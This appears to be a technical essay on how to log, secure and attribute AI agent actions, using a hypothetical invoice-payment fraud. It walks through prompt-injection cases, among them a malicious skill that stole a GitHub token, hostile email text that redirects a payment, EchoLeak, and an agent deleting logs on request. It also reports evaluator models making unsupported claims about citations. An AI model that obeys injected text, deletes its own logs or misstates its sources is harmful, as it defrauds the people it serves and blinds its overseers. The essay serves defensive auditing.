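|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Passages, input lists, tool calls and the links between them | Code that runs outside the instrumented parts, and changes made to a request after it leaves |
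| Model gateway | Full requests and responses that pass through it | Where each passage came from, local tools, and requests that go around it |
| MCP proxy | Arguments and results of MCP tools | The user's request, notes such as P6, tools built into the agent, and the model's input |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections | Which passage was behind an action, and anything on another company's machines |

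Gateways are attractive because one installation covers many agents. Wang, whose employer sells one, nevertheless warns that a gateway alone does not give a complete trace, because local planning, retrieval and tool use need to be recorded where they happen. Datadog also found agents and other applications that sent requests directly to providers such as OpenAI, so the approved gateway would have no record of them. Attackers can also compromise the gateway itself. Levine and colleagues describe how, in March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used package that can serve as a gateway.

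MCP proxies vary in how they handle traces. IBM's ContextForge records each web request, each MCP operation and the work of its plugins. IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration* says that ContextForge passes trace context along for sessions that belong to one client but treats pooled sessions, which several requests share, differently. A company that uses pooling for speed should test whether its traces are still connected.

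Operating-system capture needs the least cooperation from the agent's developers. On 30 October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of a tool that monitors running Linux applications without changes to their source code. It uses eBPF, a feature that lets small monitoring programs run inside the operating system. At this level, T3 appears as a connection from the agent's process to a bank. Applications normally encrypt their traffic, and even a readable copy would not show where one email ends and the next begins.

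The agent framework is not enough either. Datadog's security researchers found a malicious skill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. This one contained commands that the program around the model runs while preparing the skill's text, so that it can include their output. One command fetched the user's GitHub access token and sent it to the attacker. In a controlled test, the model read the finished skill and refused to carry it out, but by then the attacker already had the token.

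An input list for that run would be accurate and include the skill, but it would be misleading because the trace would show a suspicious passage, a refusal and no harmful tool call, which looks like a successful defence. The theft happened between steps one and three of the procedure, while the program was turning a file into a passage. The program should therefore record any command it runs to produce a passage, just as it records tool calls. Operating system monitoring could provide independent evidence by showing the GitHub program starting and a connection to an unfamiliar address. The researchers found a related weakness in which a project's configuration made coding agents run code before the developer had typed anything.

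If a company can set up only one capture point, the agent framework is the best choice because it is the only one where passages still have separate origins. If the company also captures requests at a gateway and saves a hash at both points, a mismatch shows that something changed the text on the way to the model. For agents that run on a provider's servers, as in the ShadowLeak attack, the company may have none of these four capture points and will depend on what the provider saves.

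### How much storage the record needs

Saving every input may sound expensive, and it is if the program copies the whole list each time. Consider a run of 30 model calls whose input grows steadily from almost nothing to 400 KB, so that the average is 200 KB. Copying every input takes

$$30 \times 200\ \text{KB} = 6{,}000\ \text{KB} = 6\ \text{MB}.$$

Nearly all of this is repetition, because each input contains the one before it. If the program saves each passage once, the texts take about 400 KB. The 30 input lists, which average 30 identifiers of 40 bytes each, add 36 KB. The total is about 436 KB, or roughly a fourteenth of the 6 MB.

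The gap widens as runs get longer. If every call adds the same amount of text, $d$, then over $n$ calls, copying the full context each time takes $d\,n(n+1)/2$ of space and storing each text once takes $d\,n$, so copying takes $(n+1)/2$ times as much. A run of 300 calls that grew at the same rate, with no compaction, would need about 600 MB with copying and about 4 MB with each text stored once, plus the lists, which could by then be as large as the texts. A program can shrink the lists by saving only what changed since the previous one.

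The hashes also save storage across runs, because passages with the same hash can share one stored copy. Levine and colleagues report that system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, made up 69% of all input tokens in the traces that Datadog analysed. Most of this text presumably repeats from run to run. Passages can share a copy only if their text is identical, so a program that inserts the current time into its instructions will produce a new hash for every call unless it saves the time as a separate passage.

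For 1,000 runs a day with 30 calls each, full copies take up 2.2 TB a year, but the passages and lists take up only about 160 GB, so disk space should rarely be the reason for not keeping the record. Privacy is a more serious objection, and a company also has to decide how long to keep the texts, what to redact and how to detect tampering.

### Why sampling is unsafe

Engineers who monitor busy systems often keep only a sample of the traces, perhaps one in a hundred. With many requests, that is enough to estimate average speed or error rates. But an investigator needs the trace of one particular run, and at that rate there is a 99% chance that it was not kept.

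Keeping only a sample of runs works even less well for incidents that involve several runs. If P6 played a part, the Northfield payment depended on at least two: the run that paid the invoice and the earlier one that wrote the note. If the system keeps each run independently with probability $p$, it keeps all $k$ runs an investigator needs with probability $p^k$. Keeping one run in ten gives a 1% chance of having both Northfield runs.

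Choosing more carefully which traces to keep helps less than one might expect. If a system decides at the start of a run, it can't base the decision on a payment to the wrong account that happens later. A system that decides at the end usually keeps traces that were slow or contained errors, but all four of the assistant's tool calls succeeded. A rule to keep every run that uses `send_money` would have kept the payment run, but probably not the run that wrote P6, which may have only read an email and made a note.

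OpenTelemetry's conventions partly allow for discarded traces. Software can offer a hook, which is company code that receives the full inputs and outputs and can save them elsewhere. The hook should run whether or not the system keeps the trace, so the saved texts survive. But the references to those texts belong on the trace spans, and if the system discards the spans, the company has no record of which run used which text. The hook should therefore write the input list to the passage store too. A client's sampling decision can also affect other systems, because a server that follows the last two digits of `traceparent` will discard its part of any trace the client isn't keeping.

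A missing trace is also ambiguous. In a post of 10 November 2026 about missing data, OpenTelemetry warns that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. With sampling, it can also mean that the run took place and the system discarded the trace as intended. A company that has to sample could sample runs of agents that read nothing from outsiders and cannot move money or data, and keep the traces from every run of an agent like the accounts assistant.

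## Keeping the record complete, private and unaltered

Engineers mostly use traces to find faults in their own software, so they have little reason to suspect that anyone has altered them. But other people may have to rely on the trace of the Northfield payment. The bank may want proof of what the assistant submitted, and an insurer may ask whether an employee chose account B. For the trace to serve as evidence, an outsider must be able to check that nobody has changed or removed any of it, and the text it refers to must still exist. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of such protection in the systems they surveyed.

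### A hash chain on three records

The usual way to make changes visible is a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before it. If $r_i$ is the content of record $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, then

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1}), \qquad h_0 = 000\ldots0$$

where $\|$ means joining two pieces of data together. Three records from the Northfield run might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

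| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P4 entered the run, sender not verified | 0000... | 7a1e... |
| 2 | T3 paid account B | 7a1e... | c93b... |
| 3 | T4 archived thread 17 | c93b... | 15f8... |

If an employee changes account B to account A in record 2 to make the payment look correct, recomputing the record's hash no longer gives c93b. If the employee also replaces the stored hash, it no longer matches the previous hash in record 3. Deleting record 2 also leaves a mismatch, because record 3 refers to c93b but the record now before it has the hash 7a1e.

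But an employee who can write to the whole file can also recompute the hash of record 3, and the altered chain will then pass every check. Deleting record 3 is even easier, since records 1 and 2 form a valid chain without it. The chain also can't detect a record that was false from the start, as record 1 would be if the program had wrongly recorded P4's sender as verified.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated agent events at ten positions. With a hash chain alone, their checking program detected edits and deletions at every position except the end of the log, where no later record could expose the change. Detection at the other nine positions presumably depends on the intruder leaving the later hashes unchanged. The program also missed every forked log, in which someone keeps two internally consistent versions and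 can show them to different people. The full system, which also seals every 100 records under a single hash and publishes a value computed from it, detected all the tampering. It took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so overhead is no reason to leave these protections out.

### Signatures, timestamps and write-once storage

The last hash, $h_3$, depends on every record before it. The company can therefore protect the whole chain by protecting this one value and the number of records.

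One way to protect the log's latest hash is to sign it with a private key. An intruder without the key can't produce a signed replacement for the chain, but one who takes over the machine holding the key can sign anything from then on, so the key should be kept on a different machine from the log. A signature also doesn't stop someone from cutting off the end of the log and presenting an older signed hash, so someone outside the system has to hold the newest one.

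A timestamping authority can provide part of this by receiving only the hash and returning a signed statement that it existed at a certain time. This stops the company from writing a record in December and dating it November. Write-once storage prevents a record from being changed or deleted before a set date.

| What someone does | Hash chain alone | With the last hash held outside | With write-once storage |
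|---|---|---|---|
| Edits or deletes a middle record | Detectable | Detectable | Prevented |
| Edits a record and recomputes all later hashes | Missed | Detectable | Prevented |
| Deletes the newest records | Missed | Detectable if the outside copy covers them | Prevented |
| Writes a false record | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Never writes the record | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The less often the company sends out the last hash, the more recent history an intruder could remove unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, suggests sending it after every privileged action in high-risk settings. For the accounts assistant, that would mean after every use of `send_money`. The hash covering T3 would then have left the company before T4 archived the email.

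Bindschaedler and colleagues publish theirs on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. They put the cost for 100,000 events at $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They say write-once storage with a hash chain is enough for internal audits, and a public blockchain is justified only when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral party beforehand. A company and its bank, for example, can usually agree on a timestamping service.

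The last two rows of the table need a different kind of check, in which the company can compare its trace with records that somebody else keeps, such as the bank's list of transfers. If a transfer has no matching tool call, either the recorder missed the call or the payment did not come from the agent.

### halo-record, an open-source example

*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a small Python package by Brian Kuan that runs inside an agent and writes each tool call, model call, data access and approval as one line of a hash-chained file. Anyone can check the file without a key or the vendor's permission. According to the package's documentation, it puts each record into a standard form before hashing it, so harmless differences in layout don't change the hash. The first record's previous hash is 64 zeros.

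The documentation is wrong to claim that a chain the company holds itself proves that nobody edited it, because the company could edit a record and recompute the rest. A commenter raised this problem in the discussion of Kuan's announcement, *Show HN*, and Kuan agreed that the safeguard lies in publishing checkpoints. Each checkpoint goes to a "witness", an outside party that stores only the number of records and the latest hash. If the company skips a checkpoint, its customers can see the gap. Kuan says the witness provides completeness, but it can show only that records have disappeared since a checkpoint, and it cannot detect an action that the software never recorded.

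Also, halo-record keeps too little information to trace a payment to an email. It hashes each call's arguments and stores a redacted summary, never the originals. An investigator who already suspected account B could perhaps confirm that suspicion, but could not read P4 or rerun the model on it. The company would still need to keep the passage store and input lists, and include their hashes in the chain.

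### Storage the agent cannot write to

The accounts assistant can open and move the company's files. If its log is one of those files, an email could tell it to delete the log after paying. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from four other countries, describes a similar case in which an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and the agent does so because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

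Yet something has to write the log while the agent runs. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, recommends one credential that can add records but cannot read, change or delete them, and a separate credential for reviewers. The program around the model should hold the add-only credential where the agent's tools can't reach it. This matters most for agents that can run commands, because a command run under the program's account may be able to use the program's credentials to add false records. It is safer to use a separate recording service that accepts events and assigns their numbers and times itself.

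### How long the provider keeps its copy

The model provider may have another copy of what the model read, but deletes it on its own schedule. The main retention periods below, for business customers and developers, come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* and Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

| Service | Usual retention | Exceptions |
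|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; at least 30 days for stored responses in the Responses API | No prompts or responses kept under zero data retention, for eligible services |
| Anthropic API | No conversation content by default | 30 days for Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their later versions; up to two years for flagged content |
| Google Cloud | Up to 90 days for flagged prompts; up to 30 days for all prompts and responses of outside models classed as "Advanced AI" | Some contracts exempt customers from the first; approved projects can get zero retention for some models |
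| Gemini API for developers | 55 days for prompts, context and outputs | None stated |

Even pages from the same provider can describe data retention differently. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes automatic deletion within 30 days, while the newer technical documentation says that Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content by default. Under either description, an investigator can't count on the provider still having the text.

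The Northfield payment took place on 16 November 2026. If Northfield first complains about the unpaid invoice on 4 January, 49 days later, a copy with a 30-day limit will be gone. The copy from the run that wrote P6 would have expired even earlier. Google's 55-day copy might still exist, but Google keeps it to detect misuse, so the company should not assume it can get that copy. The copy also wouldn't show which part of the input came from the mailbox and which came from the agent's memory.

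The terms also changed during 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse without keeping customers' data, while Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* has since announced a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud, and offers some customers zero retention until they move to it. A company should check the terms for the exact model and service it uses, and again when it changes models.

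Some services help customers keep their own copy of the record. Google Cloud can write certain requests and responses to a customer's database table, though this is off by default. For agents that run on its servers, Anthropic keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. It also has a beta feature that exports OpenTelemetry spans to a service the customer chooses. These options matter most for agents that run outside the customer's systems.

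Saving a link to each passage is not enough either. The title of the GitHub issue in the Cline intrusion soon changed, and a website can show one text to an agent and another to a person who visits later. An investigator with only a link and a hash could tell that the page had changed but not what text the agent had retrieved.

### Personal data and secrets

A store of everything an agent reads will contain things that few people should see. P5, the calendar entry, might mention a medical appointment, and a mailbox search could return a password. A hash chain doesn't keep this information private. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes a simple chained log, leaves confidentiality out of its design and tells users with sensitive data to add access controls and encryption. Every way of reducing the risk also makes the record less useful to investigators.

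| Method | What investigators can still do | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before saving | Read and search the remaining text | Searching for the removed details; replaying the exact input |
| Encryption with separate keys | Everything, while they can obtain the keys | Any reading, searching or replay after someone destroys the keys |
| Plain hash without the text | Check whether a text they already have is identical | Reading, finding reworded content, replay |
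| Keyed hash without the text | The same check, if they have the key | The same analyses, and all matching once the key is gone |
| Short retention | Everything until the deletion date | Every analysis of the text after that date |

Redaction can delete evidence needed for attribution. Software that removes personal data often looks for patterns such as account numbers, so it could delete account B from P4, P6 and T3, and with it the best clue in the case. Replacing each number with a consistent label, such as "account-2", would preserve the match. But a replay would then test the model on slightly different text, and the redacted text would have a different hash from the original.

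Plain hashes have the opposite weakness, because they can reveal short values. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so a computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. A keyed hash mixes in a secret key, so an outsider can't test guesses. Before deleting the text, the company could extract the account numbers from each passage and save a keyed hash of each one, since a hash of the whole email would not show that a number was there. An investigator with the key could still find that account B had appeared in P4 and P6, but not what P4 said about it.

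Encryption preserves the most. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the encrypted content apart from the hash chain and derive a separate key for each event:

$$K_t = \text{HKDF}(\text{master},\, t), \qquad k_{t,i} = \text{HKDF}(K_t,\, i)$$

HKDF is a standard function for making new keys from an existing one. It makes a key $K_t$ for each batch $t$ from the master secret, then a key $k_{t,i}$ for each event $i$ from the batch key. The company can give an auditor the keys for three events out of a thousand without exposing the others.

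The same idea allows deletion without breaking the chain, because the chain contains only a hash of the content. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, also clears expired encrypted content but keeps the log's rows. Destroying a key makes the text unreadable even in backups, but only if nobody can derive the key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting an event's key is useless while the batch key exists. Anyone with the master secret can likewise recreate the batch key. A company that expects to delete individual passages should give each one its own random key. Whether destroying keys satisfies data protection law depends on the circumstances, and Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that it always does.

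For the accounts assistant, I would be cautious about any method that discards the text immediately, since the fraud may take weeks to surface. It is better to keep the full text encrypted, with few authorised readers and a fixed deletion date, and the company should log each time someone reads a passage. The company can delete routine runs sooner than runs that moved money, but it has to keep the runs that wrote notes still in the agent's memory, such as P6.

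### Malicious text in the archive

If P4 contained an attack, the passage store now holds a working copy of it. If a security team asks an AI analyst to summarise the run, another language model will read that text and might follow it too. The analyst could do more damage than the accounts assistant, because it may have access to every passage in the store. Even without tools, it could repeat a false statement from the email, such as a claim that the sender was verified.

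Investigators should therefore begin with ordinary searches and comparisons, without a model. When they do use an AI analyst, they should give it only the passages it needs and no tools that can send, change or delete anything. Labeling the passages as untrusted is worthwhile but won't reliably stop the model from obeying instructions in them. To protect the investigators themselves, their software should display stored emails as plain text, including any hidden words, and should not load images or open links.

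### Legal duties and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and support monitoring of the system in use. After the 2026 amendment, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. An agent that pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but one that scores job applicants probably would.

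Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. "Provider" means whoever develops the system or markets it under their own name, which may not be the company that supplies the model. BAUER GROUP's draft compliance document, *Record-Keeping*, gives the same minimum for organisations that use such systems. A copy that a model supplier keeps for only 30 days would not meet this minimum.

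The Act is less specific about what the logs must contain. Its detailed list covers only certain biometric systems, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor human oversight. This is a legal interpretation, not a court ruling, but it is a good reason to record who approved an action and what they saw at the time.

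The most direct official advice on agent logs is the joint guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced with its partners on 1 May. It recommends protecting logs from the agents themselves, recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and keeping unified logs of exchanges between agents. It also warns that agent logs can be so large and repetitive that useful signals are hard to find. The NIST documents it refers readers to are general ones on AI risk and network security, and none is a standard for agent logs.

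## Matching a call to source text and to the agent's own account

With the passage store and the input lists, an investigator can start by taking a value from the tool call, such as the account number, and searching for it in everything the model had read by then. The search takes little compute, needs no language model, and gives the same answer every time. It can show where a value was available, but not whether the model took it from there.

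### Searching the earlier passages

Yun and colleagues write the result of this search as a set. If $s$ is the value, $a$ the action and $E_{<a}$ the external records available before that action, then

$$H(s,a) = \{\, \mathrm{id}(e) : e \in E_{<a},\ s \text{ occurs in } e \,\}$$

where $\mathrm{id}(e)$ is the identifier of record $e$. The set contains every earlier record with the value, however unlikely a source it seems, and it is empty if no record has it. The investigator searches the user's request separately. Records that arrive after the action don't count, so the bank's confirmation of T3 can't be a source for T3 even if it repeats account B.

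For the Northfield run, $E_{<a}$ is the set of passages in the input list of the model call that produced the action.

| Value searched for | Before | Passages found |
|---|---|---|
| Account B | T3 | P4, P6 |
| The invoice total | T3 | P1 |
| Account A | T3 | P1, P2 |
| 17 | T4 | P4 and every other message in thread 17 |

Searching for each argument separately is useful. T3 combined an amount that appears in the invoice with a recipient that does not, as one would expect if somebody had redirected a genuine payment. The search for account A, which the assistant didn't pay, shows that the correct number was available in two places.

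The search for 17 is useless, because every message in the thread carries that number and the model needs it to archive the thread for any reason at all. Short values also turn up by accident. If a passage contains 50 random two-digit numbers, the chance that at least one of them is 17 is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

The chance that any of 50 random eight-digit numbers matches a particular account number is about one in two million. An investigator should therefore give weight to a match on a long, rare value and almost none to a match on a short or common one, such as a thread number, a currency or the company's name.

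An empty result is harder to interpret. The model may have added two invoices together, reformatted a number, invented the value, or taken it from text that the program failed to record.

### Reformatted, partial and reworded matches

P4 might print account B with spaces while `send_money` accepts only digits. Normalising means putting both texts into a standard form before comparing them, for instance by removing spaces and hyphens, using one case for letters, and writing dates and amounts in one format. This finds matches that an exact search misses, but it can also create false ones. "1.250" usually means one thousand two hundred and fifty in Germany but one and a quarter in Britain. Removing every space in an email may also join the end of one number to the start of the next, forming an account number that isn't in the email. It is safer to pick out the numbers first and then normalise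 each one, keeping the original beside it.

Partial matches help when a passage contains only part of the value, as when an email mentions "the account ending 4821", but they are much weaker evidence than full matches. If the passages contain 500 unrelated account numbers, there is about a 5% chance that at least one ends in the same four digits. A match on the domain of an email address may fit everyone at the same company. Partial matching is still worth trying if the program truncated the passage, or if the model assembled an argument from separate passages, such as a sort code from one email and an account number from another.

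Neither method finds reworded text, like the memo that described a patient's illness without quoting the confidential note. For this, software can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

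Values near 1 suggest related meanings. Cai and colleagues combine this measure with a search for shared words in their tracing tool, NeuroTaint.

Embeddings are good at recognising a shared topic, which is often the wrong thing to measure. P1, P2 and P4 are all about paying Northfield, so all three would probably score high against any later message about the payment. "Pay account A, not account B" and "pay account B, not account A" would also score as similar, as would two account numbers that differ by one digit. The investigator has to choose a threshold score for a match. A low threshold links the call to much of the mailbox, and a high one misses a summary that kept a single sentence of the original. Long passages make this worse because one malicious sentence barely changes the embedding of a ten-page report, so comparing sentence by sentence helps.

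I would use embeddings to choose passages for a person to read, but avoid them for account numbers, addresses and file names. Even an exact match is only what Wang and colleagues call a candidate link, meaning the matched text may have contributed to the call.

### Labels attached while the agent runs

The program can record the route from source text to tool call as the agent runs, rather than searching for it afterwards. It can label each piece of data on arrival, copy the label to anything made from that data, and check the labels before each tool call. This is information-flow control, a long-established technique in computer security. *Flowsh* (2026) describes the same sequence and applies it to a command shell for agents.

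Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Data made from several inputs gets the join of their labels, written $\sqcup$:

$$T \sqcup T = T, \qquad T \sqcup U = U, \qquad U \sqcup U = U$$

A second label lists who may read the data. Joining two of these labels keeps only the readers on both lists. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

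Costa and colleagues describe two policies. Under the first, the program allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if its label is trusted. Under the second, it allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient may read the data. *Flowsh* reviews a looser combination in which satisfying either policy is enough, so the agent may send data to an unauthorised reader as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision.

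These checks normally run before tool calls, and Costa and colleagues treat the agent's answer to the user as harmless by default. But in the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, data leaked through an image URL in the answer. To stop such an attack, a company would have to check answers too, which Costa and colleagues' design allows.

### Why every call soon carries the same label

The program can't see which parts of the input shaped the model's response, so the cautious solution is to give the response the join of all the labels in the input:

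$$\ell_{\text{response}} = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n$$

One untrusted passage makes the result untrusted for as long as the passage remains in the conversation. In the Northfield run, the program retrieved P6 before the first model call. If it treats P6's "unknown" label as untrusted, all four tool calls are untrusted, including the harmless search. If it trusts P6, the newsletter and the email from T1 still make T2, T3 and T4 untrusted. More generally, if one passage in five comes from an outsider, the chance that a context of ten passages contains nothing untrusted is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

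Labels that name individual passages don't solve this, because the program would attach all six names to T3 and so only repeat the input list. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive approach: identifying the messages that influenced a response and regenerating it from those messages alone. Otherwise, the program has to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools.

### How FIDES and CaMeL keep labels useful

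FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, puts untrusted tool results into variables. The model that plans the work, the planner, sees only a variable's name. In the Northfield case this could work as follows:

1. `search_mail` returns P3 and P4, and the program replaces their text with names such as `#search_mail_0.body`.
2. The planner asks a second, isolated model, which has no tools, to extract an account number from one of these variables. The answer goes into another variable.
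3. The planner calls `send_money` with that variable as the recipient. The program fills in the number, which keeps its untrusted label.

The planner has read no text from outsiders, so the decision to pay is trusted even though the recipient is not. The company can also require the recipient to be trusted. That rule would stop the payment to account B, but it would also stop a payment to account A if the number came from the invoice, because Northfield is an outsider too. It would allow the payment to account A if the planner took the number from P2, the company's own payment record.

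The variables give an investigator better evidence than a search does. $H(s,a)$ found account B in both P4 and P6 and could not distinguish between them, whereas the variable in the call would lead to the passage that supplied the number. But if the isolated model had received both passages at once, the record would again list both.

Some tasks require the planner to read a message. FIDES lets it open a variable, but doing so makes its context untrusted. FIDES can also restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, so that an outsider's text can contribute only one bit of information to the plan.

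Costa and colleagues prove that their label checks can prevent forbidden explicit flows, in which data passes directly into a tool call. The checks don't prevent implicit flows, in which someone who can see the sequence of tool calls infers something secret from the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues consider a guarantee against both kinds of flow too restrictive, because it would in effect forbid publicly visible actions after any call that might have read secret data.

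CaMeL separates planning from reading more strictly. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain, its planner sees only the user's request and descriptions of the environment, and writes the whole plan as a Python program before reading any tool results. A simplified plan for the Northfield request might be:

```python
messages = search_mail("Northfield")
name = isolated_model("Which file is the invoice?", messages)
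invoice = read_file(name)
details = isolated_model("Find the account and amount.", invoice)
send_money(recipient=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and records what each value depends on. T4 could not happen under this plan, because nothing in P4 can add a call to `archive_thread`. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can still decide which branch of an existing plan the program follows.

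P4 could still affect the payment if it led the isolated model to choose a fake invoice, or if the planner had written a program that takes the account number from the emails. CaMeL can therefore check a security policy before each tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an injection that changes a recipient's address, which such a policy can block. Even in a normal run, the recorded dependencies would be fairly broad. `details` depends on the invoice, and the choice of invoice depends on every message in the search results, so the recipient's sources would include the newsletter.

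Both systems rely on the user, the planner and the tools being trustworthy and on the labels being correct. A company that treats everything in its agent's memory as trusted would give account B a trusted label through P6.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which includes simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o without any attacks.

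| Tasks | No policy checks | Checks with one label for the whole context | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

With the checks on, none of the attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent without them. But under FIDES the agent completed only about half of the banking tasks, down from nearly all of them. Many of these tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Hiding text helped with the other kinds of task but not with travel, partly because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

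Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair. They cite reported losses of up to 30% of tasks on AgentDojo for FIDES and CaMeL, but point out that real agents often ask a person to approve every consequential action. When these requests are counted, the unprotected agent needs the most help. With o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for all consequential calls finished 24.3% of tasks without asking anyone. This rose to 35.5% with one label for the whole context, 50.1% with FIDES, and 59.1% when the planner also knew the labels and policies.

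This seems right for a company that already requires approvals, but it is less reassuring for one whose assistant pays invoices unattended, because people who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them.

How much CaMeL reduces task completion also depends on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers configured no security policies, so these drops come from fixing the plan in advance. Checks on recipients or readers could lower the rate further.

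A company can't add these labels to a finished run. For most agents, the investigator will have the passages, the tool calls and perhaps something the agent wrote about its reasons.

### Citations need a binding

An agent can be told to name its sources, for example by writing "basis: in-4" before making a payment, where `in-4` identifies one of its inputs. Yun and colleagues tested what an investigator can conclude from such a citation. They had asked three models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to write a short explanation and a list of input identifiers before each tool call in AgentDojo Banking. They used a fixed rule to look for one action and one argument value in each of 96 saved runs, chosen without regard to whether an attack had worked. The rule found a suitable value in 64 runs.

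For each case, two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read a packet of evidence and answered three questions. Does the value occur in the user's request? Which earlier records contain it? Which of those records did the agent cite? The answer to the last question is

$$J(s,a) = H(s,a) \cap \{\, m(b) : b \in B_a \,\}$$

where $B_a$ is the list of identifiers the agent cited for action $a$, and $m$ is the binding, the stored link from each identifier to a record. The intersection keeps the records that both contain the value and appear among the citations. If the reader needs a binding to answer and the packet doesn't include it, the only justified answer is that the evidence is insufficient.

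In `rcase-001`, for example, a bill payment like the Northfield one, the bill's text (`act-01.result`) contained the recipient UK12345678901234567890. The agent's next action, `act-02`, paid that recipient and cited `in-3`. Sonnet received two versions of the evidence, which differed only in a table linking `in-3` to `act-01.result`.

| Question | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
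| Is the recipient in the user's request? | Insufficient evidence, since the packet omits the request | Insufficient evidence |
| Which earlier records contain it? | `act-01.result` | `act-01.result` |
| Which of them did the agent cite? | Insufficient evidence | `act-01.result` |

Sonnet answered the last question with `act-01.result` both with and without the table, but only the table justified that answer. Without it, `in-3` could have meant the user's request or some other input, so Sonnet's correct answer was a guess.

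Of the 64 cases, 28 needed the table in the same way. In the other 36 the agent had recorded no citation list, or the answer was an empty set whatever the identifiers meant. The results for the 28 were:

| Reader | Table supplied | Justified "insufficient evidence" | Supported answers | Unsupported claims | Unsupported but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
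| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet found every earlier occurrence of the value in all 64 cases, but it also gave a definite answer about what the agent had cited in 26 of the 28 cases where it had no basis for one. Scoring only whether answers were correct would have hidden almost all of this problem, because Sonnet's answers about citations matched the full record in 46 of the 64 cases without the table and 49 with it. The number of answers that the packet justified rose from 26 to 49.

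Asking a second model is a weak check. Without the table, Luna and Sonnet gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. Replacing the identifiers with meaningless labels reduced Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26.

Yun and colleagues also wrote a simple program that searches for the value and looks up the identifiers in the table. In every case, it answered correctly or reported insufficient evidence. That is expected, because the program follows the same rule that defines a justified answer, but it shows that the task doesn't need a language model. Even with a complete table, the models made 12 to 16 errors in 64 cases, such as adding an extra record or declining to answer when they had enough evidence.

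The study covers 13 tasks at one simulated bank, with one response per model and condition. The researchers removed the bindings on purpose, so the results don't show how often real logs lack them. A company can still easily apply the lesson by keeping each run's bindings separate, since `in-4` may name something else in the next run, and letting ordinary code do the lookup.

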